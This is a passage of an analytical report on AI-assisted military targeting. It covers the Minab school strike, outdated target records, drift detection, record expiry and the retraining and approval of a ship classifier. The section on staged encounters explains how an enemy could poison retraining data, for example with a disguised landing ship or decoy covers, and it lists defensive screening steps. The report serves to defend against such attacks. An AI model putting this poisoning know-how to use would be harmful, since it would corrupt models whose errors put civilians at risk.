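Other checks were weaker than they had been. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources, teams that advised on the civilian environment, and confirmation that a target was lawful before anyone approved the strike. By February, Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school site. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error. US doctrine also includes "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone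 started this check for Minab.

Counts of the dead differ:

- Airwars, a group in London that tracks conflicts, identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.
- Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, as Straight Arrow News reports.
- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults in Cohen's account, but the Associated Press gives 168 as the state media's figure for all the dead.
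- Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165 dead.
- Bloomberg's reports gave an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all in June, then at least 123 children and more than 150 people in September.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. The investigating officer, a general from outside Centcom, submitted a report in April, and Centcom kept it under review. In October, advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The causes were still undisclosed on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. If the report is published, it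 could change parts of this account.

If the account is broadly right, more accurate AI models would not have prevented the strike unless they were used to check the record. Newer photographs alone might not have been enough either, because somebody still had to look at them and ask whether the building was still military. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the targeting imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the wall and the playground were already there.

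### Detecting drift without confirmed outcomes

The classifier can become outdated without any change to the database. It may take weeks to confirm what a ship really was, so engineers first compare the classifier's recent inputs and outputs with those from the test.

Suppose the navy sorts ships by length. In the test images, 50% were 60 to 80 metres long, 30% were 80 to 120 metres, and 20% were longer. This month, the shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. A common measure called the population stability index compares each group's old share $q_i$ with its new share $p_i$:

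$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The index here is about 0.20. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. This value falls between the two, so somebody should find out what the longer ships are. The index doesn't measure accuracy, and the classifier may still label the longer ships correctly. A high value is therefore a reason to confirm more labels, but it doesn't prove that the model has failed.

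A change in the classifier's outputs can also be a warning. Suppose it normally labels 1 ship in 100 as a landing ship, and this week it labels 4 in 100 that way. It may be misclassifying the ferry company's new ships, or the enemy may be assembling a landing force. The statistics are the same in both cases. An analyst has to look at the ships, because dismissing a real build-up as drift could be disastrous in a crisis.

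Confidence scores are less useful for this, since they can stay high on pictures unlike anything in the training data. A second classifier, trained separately, gives somewhat better information. If the two disagree on 9% of ships, at least one of them must be wrong on 4.5% or more. Comparing them does not reveal cases where both make the same mistake.

Some changes don't show up in the pictures or the labels. Suppose the enemy navy sells five landing ships to a ferry company, which sails them along the same coast without repainting them. The classifier receives the same pictures as before and still labels the ships "landing ship", but the correct label is now "ferry". The navy using the classifier could learn of the change from a shipping register or a visit, but not from statistics on the images.

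### Detecting drift with confirmed outcomes

Confirmed labels allow the navy to measure accuracy directly. Suppose testers found that the classifier was right 90% of the time across all three labels, and it was right in 38 of the last 50 confirmed cases. That is 76%, but small samples vary by chance. If the accuracy were still 90%, the navy would expect about 45 correct answers, and the probability of 38 or fewer would be

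$$P(X\le 38)=\sum_{k=0}^{38}\binom{50}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{50-k}\approx 0.0032$$

or about 0.3%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the result. A 95% confidence interval for the present accuracy runs from about 62% to 87%. The 0.3% is not the probability that nothing has changed, which, as with backdoors, also depends on how common the problem is.

Somebody should look at the 12 errors before concluding that the whole model is at fault, because the calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If eight of the errors show the same ferry on eight different days, counting that ferry once leaves 38 right out of 43, or 88%. In that case, the classifier has a problem with one ship, and the rest of its record is close to what was expected from the test.

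Repeated checks will also produce some false alarms. If the navy checks a new batch of 50 every week, a classifier that is still 90% accurate has about a 15% chance of producing at least one result this bad within a year. The navy should choose the alarm level before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad week or overreact to an ordinary one.

A batch of 50 cases reveals only large drops in accuracy. If accuracy had fallen to 85%, the navy would have only about a 6% chance of seeing 38 or fewer correct answers. With 500 cases and a similar false-alarm rate, it would detect the same drop about three quarters of the time.

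A running score, called a cumulative sum chart, can detect a decline in accuracy without waiting for a full batch. To look for an increase in the error rate from 10% to 20%, the software adds 0.69 for each error and subtracts 0.12 for each correct label, but never lets the score fall below zero. Each change is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at a 20% error rate divided by its probability at 10%. The score stays near zero while 10% of labels are wrong and tends to climb when 20% are. The navy sets the alarm level by simulating how often a classifier with a 10% error rate would reach it.

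After an alarm, analysts should immediately take over the labelling for strike options, as they would for a suspected backdoor. The navy then has to find the cause before it decides whether to retrain the model.

### Late and selective confirmation

Port staff can confirm the same evening that a ship was a ferry, but confirming what a grey ship at a remote anchorage was may take weeks. The last 50 confirmed cases may therefore be unusually easy, and many may come from before the change the navy wants to detect. If half of them predate the new ferries, and the classifier was 90% accurate before the ferries arrived and 70% accurate after, its measured accuracy will be about 80%, and the drop will look half as large as it is.

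The software should therefore group cases by the date of the picture and show how many from each week are still unconfirmed. If staff have confirmed only a third of the ships from a given week, 95% accuracy for that week is not reassuring.

Selective confirmation is harder to correct because waiting doesn't help. Suppose 1,000 ships pass, including 40 landing ships. The classifier flags 30 of the landing ships and also 10 ferries. Patrol boats visit all 40 flagged ships and confirm 30 of the labels. Nobody visits the other 960 ships, so the 10 missed landing ships never appear in the figures.

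The navy also has to check a random sample of the unflagged ships. A 5% sample (48 ships) has about a 40% chance of including at least one missed landing ship, and a 20% sample (192 ships) has about an 89% chance. To estimate the total number of missed landing ships, the navy should multiply the number found in the 20% sample by five.

The choice of cases can also make a model look worse than it is. If analysts send only doubtful pictures for confirmation, 38 right out of 50 may be no worse than the classifier's usual score on such pictures. The 0.3% figure applies only if the navy chose the 50 cases in the same way as the test images.

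Damage assessment after a strike can have similar gaps. Cohen reports that the first two stages for Minab, which covered basic questions such as whether the missile hit its intended target, took less than a week. A missile can hit the building in the record even if the record is wrong. In the usual third stage, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered this by early July. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace this stage, while one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead. Cohen's sources also said that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still choosing targets could have used it.

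There may be good reasons to keep an investigation into blame secret, but the record can be corrected separately. If the coastal navy finds that the shed was a fish market, it should tell the database's owner the same day, and the owner should search for other entries that relied on the same old source.

### Setting expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long the navy relies on a record without checking it again. It should depend on how quickly that kind of fact changes and how much harm an error would cause. If a fact changes at random, on average once every $T$ years, the chance that it has changed $t$ years after the last check is

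$$P(\text{changed})=1-e^{-t/T}\approx \frac{t}{T}\quad\text{for small } t/T$$

A navy that accepts a 1% risk can therefore let a record age for about 1% of the average time between changes. With invented figures, and a stricter limit for strikes than for patrols:

| Fact | Average time between changes | Expiry for sending a patrol (1% risk) | Expiry for a strike (0.1% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a harbour building | 50 years | 6 months | 18 days |
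| Which warships a port hosts | 5 months | 1.5 days | Just under 4 hours |
| Position of a mobile launcher | 2 days | About 30 minutes | About 3 minutes |

The navy can estimate the rate of change from past checks. If analysts revisit 500 buildings after an average of three years and find that 30 have changed use, the rate is about 2% a year, or one change per building every 50 years.

The acceptable risk also depends on the number of strikes. If every record is as old as the 0.1% limit allows, about one in 1,000 will be false. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. A force planning an attack on that scale needs to set a stricter limit or check each site again shortly before the attack. Newser describes a recheck 24 to 48 hours before a strike as part of US procedure.

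The navy should rank its checks by the chance that a record is wrong and the harm that would follow. Before the war, analysts reportedly updated mobile sites first, which makes sense if only speed of change matters. But at the invented rate of 2% a year, a building that nobody has checked for ten years has an 18% chance of having changed its use. If it stands beside a housing estate, it may need checking before a launcher in the desert.

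Some events should make a record expire early. If somebody writes a remark about a site in any connected system, the site's database entry should expire at once, even if nobody has yet decided whether the remark is right. The 2019 remark about Minab could have done this if the two systems had been linked.

### What an expired record should block

The alerts that CNN described gave commanders a warning but let them proceed. In the coastal system, ordinary software outside the language model could enforce stronger rules:

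- When a database entry expires, the system can't offer a strike on the shed, but it can offer a reconnaissance flight. It still shows the old entry with its date, because it may be a useful lead.
- When the classifier's approval expires because of drift, its labels can help analysts decide which pictures to examine first but can't support a strike option.
- When the test evidence expires, the same restriction applies until the testers have finished a new test, even if nobody has noticed any errors.

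Exceptions are necessary when, for example, a ship beside the shed is firing at a patrol boat and the crew can see the threat without the database. A named officer should approve exceptions one target at a time and record the reason for each, so that nobody can dismiss a thousand expired records with one decision. An exception is harder to justify in a planned attack if the navy chooses when to start.

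Blocks can encourage false confirmations, because analysts with 1,000 expired entries to renew before an attack may click "confirmed" without looking. The software can make this harder by requiring a new image or a second source for each renewal. At 30 minutes per entry, these checks would take 20 analysts just over three eight-hour days. If the navy doesn't have those analysts, it should attack fewer targets or start later. Finding enough analysts may be difficult. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely fill targeting jobs even in 2017.

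### Whether AI can find outdated records

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error behind the Minab strike, and that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the disaster. The school appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts propose that software compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person.

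Checking for outdated records is a sensible use of AI because software can compare thousands of entries with new images and public maps much faster than analysts can. Minab would probably have been an easy case, since the wall, the playground and the school's online presence contradicted the record.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify it. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that they can find errors, but it doesn't show how many they miss or how many correct records they flag.

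Suppose 500 of 10,000 entries are outdated, and a tool flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of the correct entries. Analysts then have 1,400 flagged entries to examine, about a third of which are outdated. Of the 8,600 unflagged entries, 50 are still outdated. That is 0.6%, far lower than the original 5% but still about six times the 0.1% limit for a strike. The absence of a flag should therefore not be enough to renew an entry's expiry date.

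Testers could measure both error rates by giving the tool old versions of entries that analysts have since corrected, mixed with entries that analysts have recently confirmed. The result would probably be too favourable, because the errors analysts have corrected are the ones that were easiest to notice.

Public sources can also be wrong. A public map may be older than the navy's own record, and an enemy can protect a fuel depot by listing it as a school. The safest rule is that public evidence can stop a strike until an analyst has investigated, but can never justify one. An enemy could exploit this rule to delay attacks, so the navy should plan for such delays.

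Better detection would not have solved the other problems that officials described. An analyst had already noticed the change at Minab, and a link between two systems could have passed on the analyst's remark without any AI. Commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings about old intelligence, so another warning might have made no difference.

The new functions could also increase the over-reliance that investigators criticised. Some Centcom staff already expected Maven to find stale intelligence, and now have more reason to. The coastal system should therefore display what its tool has and has not checked, for example "checked against a satellite image of 3 May; no public listings searched", instead of a green tick.

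## Retraining on recent encounters and approving the update

Suppose the drift alarm was right and the coastal classifier keeps labelling the ferry company's new ships as landing ships. The navy could train a new version on the pictures it has of these ships, but that version might be worse in other ways. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that a model that was ready when fielded can later become "un-ready", for instance after retraining. They want forces to keep strict control of model versions and sign contracts that let them inspect and update the models they buy.

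### Whether to retrain at all

Retraining changes the classifier's behaviour on every ship, including those it already labels correctly, so the navy should first check whether a smaller repair would be enough.

| Fault | Repair | New tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| The shed's database entry is false | Correct the entry and any copies of it | Recommendations that used the entry |
| A forged or outdated port notice gets into the summaries | Remove or replace the notice | Summaries and rankings that used it |
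| Landing ships generally score higher than other ships, but the system raises too many or too few alerts | Move the alert threshold | False alarms and missed landing ships |
| New ferries score as high as real landing ships | Retrain the classifier | Everything that depends on the classifier |

Testers can try a new threshold on stored scores in an afternoon. Suppose the system raises an alert when the landing-ship score reaches 90%. In a test with 40 landing ships and 5,000 other ships, it catches 34 of the landing ships and raises 20 false alarms. With the threshold at 70%, it catches 38 and raises 90 false alarms. The navy would have to decide whether catching four more landing ships is worth 70 more false alarms. No threshold can separate the new ferries from landing ships if both get the same scores.

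Even then, retraining may be unnecessary. If the company has only four new ferries, analysts could add their names, dimensions and usual routes to the reference database, and the display could show when a ship matches a registered ferry. The alert should stay on the screen, because an enemy ship can copy a ferry's appearance or broadcast the ferry's identity. Retraining makes more sense if shipyards are delivering many ferries of this shape and analysts can't add them to the database fast enough.

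### One ferry, from the quay to a new version

If the navy does retrain, a picture of one of the new ferries might go through nine steps:

1. Record. A satellite photographs the ship, and the software saves the picture, the classifier's version, its label and score, and what the commander did next. The watch officer approves the log at the end of the shift and can add remarks but not delete entries.
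2. Confirm. A patrol boat sees cars driving off the ramp, and the port log gives the ship's name. An intelligence analyst who hasn't seen the classifier's label approves the finding that it is a ferry.
3. Label. Two people label the picture separately. A supervisor settles any disagreement and approves the label.
4. Quarantine. The picture waits in a store that the training software can't read. The data custodian approves its release only after the screening.
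5. Screen. A security team checks the picture's provenance, runs the data filters and looks for signs that somebody staged the encounter. The head of the team approves or rejects the whole batch.
6. Train. Engineers train a candidate version on the new pictures and a selection of old ones. The chief engineer signs the list of data and settings, so that someone else can repeat the run.
7. Compare. Independent testers run the old and new versions on the same cases, which the engineers have never seen, and search the new one for hidden triggers. The chief tester approves the report.
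8. Release in stages. The fielding authority approves each stage separately.
9. Keep the old version ready. The fielding authority approves the conditions for switching back in advance, so the watch officer can do it at night without asking anyone.

The quarantine gives contrary evidence time to arrive. A shipping register might show two weeks later that the "ferry" belongs to the enemy's navy. Discarding a picture before training is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

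Automatic screening can catch some faults. Blake, who works for the security company Owl Cyber Defense, warns in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority* that a force that retrains a drifting model on unchecked data may train it on bad data. He recommends a coarse filter for irrelevant or low-quality items, followed by a finer one for wrong formats and impossible values. Such filters would reject a ship 9,000 metres long but accept a genuine, sharp photograph of an enemy ship disguised as a ferry.

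In the first stage of release, the new version runs alongside the old one on live images, and only the testers see its labels. The navy might do this for four weeks, then use the new version in one harbour, and then along the whole coast. About 770 ships pass in four weeks. If only 10 landing ships a year come to attack, the navy should expect fewer than one during the trial, so it would learn a lot about how the new version labels ferries but almost nothing about how it labels landing ships, which matter most. Testers should therefore run old recordings of landing ships through the new version as well.

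The US Army takes a similar approach with software agents on its networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that staff check the agents' work daily, retrain them when necessary and give them more independence in small steps. In October 2026 a human still supervised all of their work. Richard and colleagues would also retest agents that nobody has retrained, which they call re-baselining. They treat fielding an agent as a decision that officials have to keep making.

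If engineers switch back to the old version, analysts have to label the new ferries, which it still can't recognise. Engineers also need to restore that version's threshold and image processing along with its weights, because the old weights may give different answers with the new processing.

### What the encounter records leave out

The archive is missing some encounters because clouds hide some ships, patrol boats visit the ships that look suspicious, and crews under attack have little time to fill in forms.

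Ukraine has far more recent combat data than a force at peace. In December 2024 the founder of OCHI, a system that collects video from Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that it had gathered 2 million hours of footage since 2022. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine would let allies train their models on its combat data. An ally can learn from this data how real equipment looks under camouflage, smoke and fire. However, a drone that loses its radio link may never transmit its last pictures, so even a huge archive can contain too little footage from the most heavily jammed areas. The ally also can't visit the site to check what a blurred vehicle was.

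A person or a program also has to choose which clips to send for training. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) describes a $25 million contract to put a camera system on five US destroyers. The system identifies and tracks other vessels and sends selected clips ashore for retraining. If the selection favours moments when the software was unsure, the engineers will get useful pictures of difficult ships, but none of ships that the software confidently misidentified. Adding a small random sample of clips would help fill this gap.

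The worst way to fill a gap in the training data is with the classifier's own answers. In the earlier selective confirmation example, the classifier missed 10 of 40 landing ships and nobody visited them. If the navy adds these 10 to the training set as ferries because nobody objected, a quarter of the landing ships in the new data will have the wrong label. The next version may miss more of them, and its mistakes will go into the version after that. Unconfirmed ships should stay unlabelled. The navy already needs to visit a random sample of unflagged ships to measure how many landing ships the classifier misses. It can add this sample to the training set, with extra weight to make up for the unflagged ships it didn't visit.

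### How the system's advice changes the data

The ranking software is also difficult to retrain because commanders act on its advice, which changes the outcomes it learns from. Suppose it recommended sending a patrol boat to meet each of 20 suspicious ships, and 18 of them turned away from the coast. A program that learns from these outcomes would rate patrol boats very highly. But if 17 of those 18 were ferries and cargo ships that were due to turn there anyway, the patrols changed the course of at most one ship.

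To estimate the effect of a patrol, the navy needs similar cases in which it did something else. When two harmless options look equally good, such as a patrol boat and a drone flight, the software could choose between them at random and record that it did so. Nobody should do this with strikes, so the navy may be unable to learn from past outcomes which option works best in those cases.

Strikes can also destroy the evidence of what a target was. If the navy hits the shed and records "military depot destroyed", that record should never count as confirmation that the shed was a depot, because the wording may come straight from the database entry that led to the strike. If the shed was actually a fish market, adding the record to the training data would label it as a correctly identified target.

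Analysts can introduce the same circularity if they see the classifier's label first, so the analyst in the second step doesn't see it beforehand. The log records the classifier's label, which lets the navy later compare how often analysts agree with the classifier with and without having seen its label.

### Encounters that an opponent has staged

An enemy who suspects that the navy retrains on recent encounters can stage encounters for it to learn from. Suppose the enemy fits a landing ship with a false funnel, paints a company name on its side and sails it to the small harbour every Tuesday for two months. The ship unloads cars, and the port logs it as a ferry. The satellite takes six pictures on each of the eight visits, so the navy gets 48 genuine pictures whose labels seem well confirmed. The next version of the classifier may label landing ships with that funnel as ferries.

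The ship can carry real cargo the whole time. Decoys can work similarly. If analysts identify dozens of dummy missile launchers by their badly fitted covers, and engineers train a model on these examples, the enemy can put a badly fitted cover on a real launcher so that the model may mistake it for a dummy.

A few precautions make staging more expensive:

- Engineers limit how much any one ship, place or source contributes to training. The 48 pictures count as one ship on eight dates, and the training run might use four of them.
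- Testers train one candidate with the suspicious group of pictures and another without it. If only the first labels older landing ships "ferry", an analyst investigates before anyone releases it.
- The confirming analyst looks for evidence that would be expensive to fake, such as years of insurance records or the ship's construction history.
- Somebody asks what the enemy would gain if the model learned this lesson.

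None of these works every time. A patient enemy could use several ships or start years ahead, and a strict limit also slows learning about a real new ferry.

Friendly forces can unintentionally create misleading examples. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that in November 2025 the US Army's 4th Infantry Division spent a week training models on wrecked vehicles at its firing range. The models then identified a wreck as a tank, which generated a fire mission. According to ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), a drone supplied live video for the exercise, and soldiers trained and deployed the models with company staff. ExecutiveGov reports that the division's commander said the software did well on single targets and that later tests would involve several at once.

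The wrecks were sensible targets for an exercise. But if somebody later adds pictures of them to a general collection with the label "tank", a model may learn to recommend strikes on vehicles that are already destroyed, which can be numerous on a battlefield. The pictures should be labelled "wreck used as a practice target", and their provenance record should exclude them from the training data for models meant for combat.

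### Why peacetime encounters may mislead in a crisis

Even honest, complete and correctly labelled peacetime data describe a different situation from the one the navy is preparing for. One difference is how common landing ships are. Suppose a grey shape in the haze is 20 times as likely to appear in a picture of a landing ship as in a picture of another ship. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{landing ship}\mid\text{shape})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{shape})}=20\times\frac{P(\text{landing ship})}{P(\text{other})}$$

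In peacetime, when 1 ship in 1,000 is a landing ship, the ship in this picture has about a 2% chance of being one. In a crisis in which 1 in 10 is a landing ship, the same picture implies a chance of about 69%. A classifier retrained mainly on peacetime traffic learns that "ferry" is nearly always the right guess for an unclear picture, a mistake that would do the most harm in a crisis.

If only the proportions change, engineers can correct the scores with this formula without retraining. They need an estimate of the new proportion, and intelligence officers will probably disagree about it, so the system could show the result for several estimates.

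Behaviour also changes in a crisis. Landing ships may sail at night with their radio transponders off, and ferries may leave their routes to evacuate civilians. A model that learned from peacetime data that ferries keep to timetables could treat an evacuation as an attack. More peacetime data would only reinforce this lesson. The navy should therefore keep pictures from past crises and exercises permanently, and mark which lessons came only from peacetime.

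### Forgetting and the regression test

The new version may also lose skills that the old one had, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two, and it quickly began to get the first sums wrong.

It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. Training changes the weights $w$ to reduce the errors on the pictures it uses. If engineers include only new ferries, nothing in the calculation penalises a new mistake on an old landing ship. They can add the old pictures back:

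$$L(w)=L_{\text{new}}(w)+\lambda\,L_{\text{old}}(w)$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ and $L_{\text{old}}$ measure the errors on new and old pictures, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old ones count. With $\lambda=0$, training does nothing to keep the network accurate on old pictures. If a supplier won't hand over the old pictures, engineers can instead penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task, although this usually preserves old skills less well. Neither method guarantees that the network keeps every skill, so the testers have to measure what it lost.

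They do this with a regression test, which checks whether an update still gets right what the previous version got right. Suppose they run both versions on 500 older cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

The update makes 30 correct answers wrong and corrects 10 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%.

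To see whether this could be luck, the testers look only at the 40 cases on which exactly one version is right. The other 460 can't show which version is better. If the two were equally good on cases like these, each of the 40 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, is

$$p=2\sum_{k=30}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{40}\approx 0.0022$$

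or about 0.2%. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points.

Both versions were tested on the same pictures, and pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. If the testers compared 450 out of 500 with 430 out of 500 as separate samples, they would get a probability of about 5% and might dismiss the loss as chance. As in the drift check, repeated pictures of one ship should count as one case.

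The average can hide a much larger loss in one type of ship. Suppose the 500 cases include 100 landing ships, of which the old version caught 92. The update misses 22 of those 92 and catches 2 that the old version missed, so it catches 72. On the other 400 ships, it makes 8 new errors and corrects 8 old ones. The whole net loss is then in landing ships, where detection has fallen by 20 percentage points.

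The engineers might reply that the update does much better on recent cases. Say it gets 90% of 200 recent pictures right, while the old version gets 70%. If a share $s$ of future traffic resembles the recent cases and the rest resembles the old ones, the update improves overall accuracy when

$$20s>4(1-s)$$

which means when $s$ is more than one sixth. Along a coast full of new ferries, the update could easily pass this test. It would still miss 28 of every 100 landing ships instead of 8, and the navy may care far more about those than about false alarms on ferries. The gain may also be smaller than it looks. If the 200 test pictures show the same four ferries as the training pictures, the classifier may have learned to recognise those particular ships.

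The navy should therefore reject this update as a general replacement. Engineers could retrain the system on more pictures of the old landing ships, or the navy could use the new version only to prioritise pictures from the ferry harbour, with an analyst checking each one.

A regression test that finds no significant loss doesn't prove there is none. If another update broke 12 cases and fixed 8, the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance would be about 50%, but the 95% interval would still allow a loss of up to 2.5 percentage points. The navy should decide in advance how large a loss it can accept for each kind of ship, and approve the update only if the whole interval is below that limit.

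Reusing the same cases also weakens the test. If engineers try ten candidates on the same 500 cases and choose the best, its score will be partly luck. Testers should keep a second sealed set of cases for the chosen candidate, and replace some of the cases after each update.

### How quickly US forces update their models

Project AMMO, which updates the models that underwater drones use to find mines, is the best-documented American effort to shorten this process. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, signed agreements with five companies in autumn 2022, according to ExecutiveBiz. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy used the companies' tools in an exercise in autumn 2023 and cut model update time by 97%, from six months to a few days. Verdict reports that each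 company had deployed its part of the process by April 2024.

In April 2025 Domino Data Lab, one of the companies on the project, received $16.5 million, and the project began to expand beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In late April 2026 the Navy, preparing to hunt for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz, awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reports that the software also monitors how models perform in the field and sends out corrections.

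The stated time savings vary. Domino Data Lab's chief operating officer told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year. The company's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* claims that retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment time from 6 months to 6 days. These figures measure elapsed time, not error rates. A buyer would also want to know whether the drones still recognise Russian mines after the week of retraining, since the Navy may need to send them back to the Baltic.

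The Army conceived its counterpart, Project Linchpin, in 2022. Its product lead called it "all the boring parts of AI", meaning infrastructure, standards, governance and process (DefenseScoop, 2024). The Army planned to make it a formal programme by 2026, with TITAN, an intelligence ground station, as its first user (Defense One, 2023). Linchpin collects and validates sensor data, trains models, sends them to the field and monitors them there. It also lists software components and records where the data came from (European Security & Defence, *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin*, 2025).

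In October 2025 the general in charge said the Army would probably rename Linchpin and put it under its new command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), but he didn't expect the Army to give up the capability (Minadeo, 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*). The network is still at an early stage. After an exercise in July 2026 with about 10,000 participants, Army officials called it "ready to scale", while the general whose division tested it called it "functional but not optimized" (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). In September, III Armored Corps became the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a new fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*).

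In December 2025 the Army official responsible for NGC2 said that soldiers and developers should be able to fine-tune models close to the fighting (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). Striveworks (2026), whose software the 4th Infantry Division used, claims that users can retrain or adapt models "in minutes rather than months". Minutes are not enough for anyone to confirm what was in the new pictures or examine the cases that the model gets wrong because of the update.

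The Army is also building a shared "model armory". Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) explains that a unit could request a model for certain vehicles in a certain region and weather and tailor it. Other units could reuse and adapt the result. This would save a lot of work, but a unit's mistakes could spread along with its improvements. Each model should come with its operating envelope, training records and regression results, and any unit that adapts it should retest it.

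Sending out an approved update can also take time. Bradley Boyd, a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, told European Security & Defence that an enemy will probably change how its targets look, making the data behind a recognition model obsolete. He thinks the military's networks can't yet deliver wireless updates well enough to models in the field, so some systems will lag behind. For a while, models on two ships in the same fleet could label the same vessel differently. The ships' displays should show the model version, or officers may mistake a difference in software for a difference in sensor readings.

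### Speed, screening and pre-approved changes

Fielding an update quickly may introduce an unknown fault, but delaying it for more checks leaves a known fault in place. Suppose the navy could field the update for the new ferries after 2 days with basic checks, or after 21 days with full screening. Until the update is fielded, the old version raises six false alarms a day about the new ferries, and each takes up three hours of a patrol boat's time. Over the extra 19 days, false alarms would take up 342 hours of patrol boat time.

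If there is a 2% chance that an enemy staged the new encounters, and full screening would catch half of such attempts, waiting has a 1% chance of preventing a poisoned update. Waiting is then worthwhile if a poisoned update would do the navy more harm than losing 34,200 boat-hours. One successful landing could do more harm than that, but the 2% is a guess. At 0.02%, the quick update would look much better.

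The navy can often take the less demanding option of restricting the system while the screening continues. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each of the six ferries, the extra work takes an hour a day, and most of the boats can stay in port. If there are enough analysts, it could therefore release an urgent change at once, as long as the change only withholds labels or sends cases to analysts. A change that makes the software more likely to support a strike or label a ship harmless should wait for the full tests. So should a change to the threshold, even though it takes only a minute to make.

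Medical device regulators can save some time without removing the tests by approving planned changes in advance. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company might get advance approval to retrain its X-ray-reading software on images from a new scanner model, provided the retrained software meets set accuracy limits.

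A plan for the coastal classifier could let engineers add new civilian ships to the training set, as long as they kept the same satellite and training method. The fielding authority would accept the update without a new review if tests ruled out a loss of more than 1 point on older cases overall and a loss of more than 2 points on landing ships. These limits determine how many cases the testers need. With only 100 landing ships, they couldn't normally rule out a 2-point loss unless the update clearly improved detection. A new label, satellite or stretch of coast would need a full review, as would any new use of the labels in strike options.

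The comparison with medicine is limited because patients don't usually disguise their illnesses to corrupt the next version of the software, and doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later. The FDA is also separate from the companies it regulates, whereas a defence ministry may order, test, approve and use the same system. An enemy who learned the navy's acceptance tests could stage encounters that pass them. The navy should therefore keep the test cases secret from the engineers, suppliers and enemy, and the plan should let the security team stop an update even if it meets every numerical limit.

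## Testing for terrain, infrastructure and weather

An updated classifier can pass every regression test and still fail in the first snow of winter, because regression tests cover only the conditions in their stored cases. The navy therefore has to decide which conditions to test. Its choice also limits the operating envelope, since the fielding authority has no grounds to approve the system for untested conditions.

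### Listing the conditions

The list of test conditions should start from how a crisis might unfold, and only then turn to the pictures the navy has. An enemy planning a landing may wait for thick fog, and then most of the pictures that matter will be foggy. Fog may therefore need more than 5% of the tests even if it covers the coast on only 5% of days.

| Condition | A possible change on the coast | What might go wrong |
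|---|---|---|
| Terrain | From a sandy bay to a rocky inlet | Rocks at low tide look like small boats |
| Season | Ice forms in the harbour | The ship's outline merges with the ice |
| Light | Low winter sun | A long shadow changes the ship's apparent shape |
| Weather | Fog, snow, or spray on a patrol boat's camera | Part of the ship disappears |
| Camouflage | Nets over the bow ramp | The classifier misses a landing ship |
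| Sensor | A satellite with a steeper view or coarser pictures | Details that the classifier relies on are missing |
| Building use | The town turns the shed into a shelter | The map still marks a military depot |
| Roads and ports | A storm destroys a bridge | The system recommends a route that no longer exists |
| Power | The mains supply fails | Servers stop, and the harbour lights go out |
| Communications | The data link fails | The display keeps showing an old picture |
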